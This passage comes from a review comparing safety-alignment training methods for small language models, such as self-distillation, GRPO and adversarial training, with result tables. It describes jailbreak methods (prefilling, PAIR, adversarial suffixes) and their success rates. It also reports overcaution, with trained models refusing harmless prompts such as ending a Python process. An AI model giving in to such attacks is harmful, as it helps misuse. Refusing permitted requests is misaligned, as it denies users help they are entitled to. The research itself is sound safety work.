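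Σₜ KL( p_teacher(· | c, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ p_student(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

where the dot stands for every token in the vocabulary. Some versions swap the teacher and student in the divergence.

Suppose the student would begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" 80 per cent of the time and "Sorry" 20 per cent, while the teacher's figures are 5 and 95 per cent. The loss at this token is 1.34 nats, and training moves the student towards "Sorry". The loss is zero wherever the two copies give the same probabilities.

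The student receives this correction even if it wrote a complete scam email. It never has to produce an acceptable response, so the sampling limit applies to the instructed teacher instead. The loss doesn't require a judge either, although someone has to label which prompts are harmful.

Lee and colleagues compared this approach with THINKSAFE and GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B. Lower safety averages are better, and the hours include generating the data.

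| Training | Safety average | Reasoning average | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 45.0% | – |
| Filtered self-generated data (THINKSAFE) | 29.65% | 44.0% | 3.05 |
| THINKSAFE with token matching on harmless prompts | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.45 |
| GRPO | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |
| On-policy distillation | 28.9% | 45.7% | 37.2 |

On-policy distillation was slightly safer than THINKSAFE and preserved reasoning better, but took twelve times as long. Token matching, which replaces ordinary SFT on the harmless prompts, trains the model to reproduce the original model's probabilities at every token of saved responses. It was safer than on-policy distillation and took less than a tenth of the time. Comparing full token probabilities may therefore provide much of the benefit even without fresh samples. These results come from single-turn prompts and one very small model, which Lee and colleagues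 trained with LoRA, a method that changes few weights.

### OPSA and the first tokens of a response

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, tested a version of on-policy self-distillation called OPSA on five models, training all the weights. They argue that SFT trains equally on all parts of a response, although the first few tokens largely decide whether a model refuses. On 500 responses to harmful prompts, the instructed teacher and the original model differed most in the first ten tokens, and the gap shrank after about 30. The two also differed strongly at words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Here" and "Sure".

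The table compares OPSA with Fu and colleagues' own reproduction of THINKSAFE on the same prompts. In each cell, the THINKSAFE result comes first.

| Model | Harmful responses | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19.0% → 15.4% | 14.8% → 6.4% | 44.3% → 48.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.8% → 3.9% | 4.6% → 11.9% | 67.8% → 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.1% → 1.9% | 8.1% → 6.2% | 83.3% → 86.6% |
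| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 42.0% → 32.3% | 13.9% → 6.3% | 57.6% → 60.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 10.0% → 8.8% | 8.0% → 4.1% | 71.1% → 71.8% |

OPSA preserved reasoning better on every model and reduced harmful responses on four of the five. It also refused harmless prompts less often, but part of that difference could come from an extra instruction that told OPSA's teacher to help with harmless prompts and not refuse them. The THINKSAFE reproduction had no equivalent instruction.

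The reproduction also weakens the claim that self-generated data protects reasoning. It lowered the smallest model's reasoning average from 51.7 to 44.3 per cent, whereas Lee and colleagues' version caused a drop of only about one point. The benchmarks partly differ, but LoRA may account for much of the protection in the original experiments.

A teacher can only pass on behaviour that its instruction brings out. Fu and colleagues measured this with the teacher flip rate, the share of harmful requests on which an instruction turns the model's unsafe answer into a safe one. A weak instruction flipped 11 per cent of the smallest Qwen model's answers, and training with it gave an overall safety score of 64 out of 100. An instruction that flipped 78 per cent gave a score of 84. The best of the three instructions used to train the smaller DeepSeek model flipped only 54 per cent and gave a score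 of 73.

Fu and colleagues report no matching rise in over-refusal, but their figures for the smallest Qwen model show one. On WildBenign, a set of harmless prompts, the model refused 0.3 per cent after training with the weak instruction and 23.5 per cent after training with the strong one. The strong instruction includes the words "Your only allowed action is to refuse" and forbids even a safer version of the requested content. Training with it therefore teaches curt refusals and discourages the careful ones that many sensitive questions need.

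OPSA's advantage also depends on the attack. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening words of a compliant answer and the model has to continue. These attacks succeeded 8.2 per cent of the time against the larger DeepSeek model after THINKSAFE and 0.4 per cent after OPSA. But PAIR, which keeps refining its prompts, succeeded more often after OPSA than after THINKSAFE on three of the five models. A low average success rate can hide weaknesses. Human-written jailbreaks succeeded in only 0.7 per cent of attempts against Qwen3-8B after OPSA, yet at least one of them worked for 62 per cent of the harmful behaviours tested.

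### How correction fails late in a response

The teacher's corrections get worse as an unsafe response grows longer. In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) let an untrained student begin answering harmful requests, then had the instructed teacher continue from where the student stopped. The share of continuations that ended safely fell sharply as the student's part got longer. The teacher is still a language model predicting the next words, and several paragraphs of compliance are usually followed by more compliance. Corrections at these late tokens can therefore teach the student little about refusing.

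Training on longer responses helps as long as the teacher can still rescue them. Qwen3-1.7B answered 80.3 per cent of harmful requests safely after training on the first 32 tokens of each response, compared with 85.1 per cent for 512 tokens and 82.8 per cent for 1,024. EOPSA adjusts the limit during training to the longest of three preset lengths at which the teacher rescues at least 75 per cent of responses. In this experiment, the limit rose from 128 to 1,024 tokens after 50 steps, and the model answered 86.1 per cent of harmful requests safely.

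Much of the teacher's correction is also unrelated to safety, because the instruction changes the teacher's writing style. About 8 per cent of tokens accounted for 80 per cent of the divergence, and roughly half of the divergence at those tokens involved punctuation, wording or differences in confidence. EOPSA trains only on tokens where the teacher shifts towards caution, for instance where the student would write "First" and the teacher "But". This selection left about seven tokens per response and improved safety more than the length limit did.

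Liu and colleagues also ran the main alternatives on the same model.

| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Safe answers to harmful requests | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 0.2% | 62.8% |
| THINKSAFE | 79.5% | 2.6% | 60.3% |
| GRPO | 83.7% | 13.4% | 60.0% |
| Standard on-policy distillation | 83.5% | 6.8% | 60.5% |
| OPSA | 88.7% | 10.6% | 59.9% |
| EOPSA | 91.2% | 6.2% | 61.7% |
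| STAR-1, with a larger teacher | 88.3% | 22.8% | 57.3% |

THINKSAFE caused the least over-refusal of any training method on all three models in the main comparison. GRPO was safer than THINKSAFE on all three, which contradicts Lee and colleagues' result on Qwen3-0.6B. Lee and colleagues' safety average counts over-refusal, and GRPO caused much more of it in Liu and colleagues' tests, so the scoring could explain part of the disagreement, and different rewards and training settings could explain the rest. Each group's method did well in its own comparison, so none of these rankings is reliable without independent replication.

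### Training on successful attacks

*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) almost reverses the filter by training only on responses that a judge considers harmful. The student receives a disguised harmful request, such as one with an added string of characters, while the teacher receives the original. The teacher usually refuses the original, so it can correct the student at each step of a harmful answer. For Llama 3 8B, the researchers also instructed the teacher to refuse. They left out requests that the teacher itself fulfilled, and they generated new attacks after each round.

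They then attacked each model with 100 harmful requests not used in training. Before training, at least one attack worked for every request. Afterwards, at least one worked for 14 per cent of requests on Qwen2.5-14B and 8 per cent on Llama 3 8B. The figures for distributional adversarial training (DAT), a defence that uses a fixed refusal as its target, were 44 and 47 per cent.

Adversarial Self-Distillation also kept refusals varied. In 100,000 responses to undisguised harmful requests, the Qwen model trained with this method gave 99,981 different responses. The model trained with DAT gave only 268, and a single one accounted for 99.7 per cent of its total. This count treats two wordings of the same refusal as different, so it doesn't show that the varied responses were more useful. When the researchers forced the models to begin with eight tokens of a compliant answer, the Adversarial Self-Distillation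 model often still turned back to a refusal, whereas the DAT model mostly produced broken text.

The training also caused severe over-refusal. Akhondzadeh and colleagues measured this with XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. The share that Qwen answered fell from 84 to 31 per cent, and Llama's fell from 80 to 44 per cent. Qwen's refusal rate on harmless prompts containing words with a second, dangerous meaning rose from 8 to 68 per cent. In one case it called ending a Python process inappropriate, then gave the commands for doing so. These models were trained on ordinary prompts alongside the attacks. Without the ordinary prompts, Llama answered none of the XSTest prompts after one round.

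### Distillation from a stronger model

A stronger teacher can supply responses that the student would almost never write, and some students need them. In Lee and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B's safety average improved by 14.3 points after training on responses from Qwen3-1.7B, a model of similar size, and by 8.0 points after training on its own responses. On the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the safety average was 13.6 per cent with STAR-1 and 19.1 per cent with THINKSAFE.

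These gains often come with a loss of reasoning ability. STAR-1 lowered the larger DeepSeek model's reasoning average from 67.7 to 64.5 per cent, while THINKSAFE left it at 67.6. How unfamiliar the training text is to the model may matter more than the teacher's size. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on responses from the small DeepSeek model, its reasoning average fell by 22.6 points. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a text is easier for a model to predict. Qwen3-1.7B's perplexity was 1.55 on its own safety data and 7.35 on STAR-1's.

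Training on teacher data doesn't always weaken reasoning, and several sets of it raised Qwen3-8B's reasoning average. SafeChain's data raised it from 76.1 to 78.7 per cent but also made the model less safe.

Instruction-tuned models without long reasoning can lose general ability too. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher is given a written safety policy, with SFT on examples that a stronger model wrote under the same policy. On Qwen2.5-7B, both methods cut the average rate of unsafe responses from 31.5 per cent to 8 per cent or less. SFT lowered the average score on three tests of knowledge and reasoning from 43.8 to 38.0 per cent, whereas self-distillation raised it slightly, to 44.6 per cent.

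Training a model on its own answers can also work as well as training it on a larger teacher's when the aim is helpfulness on sensitive questions. In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models restate a sensitive prompt as the legitimate need behind it, then rewrite their original answers to meet that need. A judge kept only the rewrites it found more helpful, and the models trained on those. The judge preferred the trained Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the original model's 89.7 per cent of the time, compared with 83.4 per cent when a 122-billion-parameter teacher had written the training answers. The two Mistral models didn't improve consistently with either source. The same judge filtered the data and graded the results, although two other judges agreed with its main findings.

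### The limits side by side

None of the alternatives avoids every limit. Askin and colleagues found that even on-policy distillation can pass on hidden traits. In the table, "on-policy self-distillation" means training with an instructed copy of the same model.

| Limit | Rejection-sampled self-distillation | Reinforcement learning | On-policy self-distillation | Distillation from a stronger model |
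|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the behaviour to be sampled | Yes, though steering helps | Yes | No, but the instructed copy must show it | Only from the teacher |
| Learns from failures | No | Yes; with pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO also needs a success on the same prompt | Yes | No, in its usual form |
| Depends on a judge | Yes | Yes | Not for the loss, but some versions use one to choose instructions or responses | Usually, to filter the data |
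| Narrows variety | Yes in mathematics; untested for refusals | Yes in mathematics, but less than training on successes alone | Yes on science questions; refusals stayed varied in one safety test | Untested for refusals |
| Carries hidden traits | Yes | Yes, in a coding test | Untested with a safety instruction; yes for on-policy distillation from a misaligned teacher | Yes |
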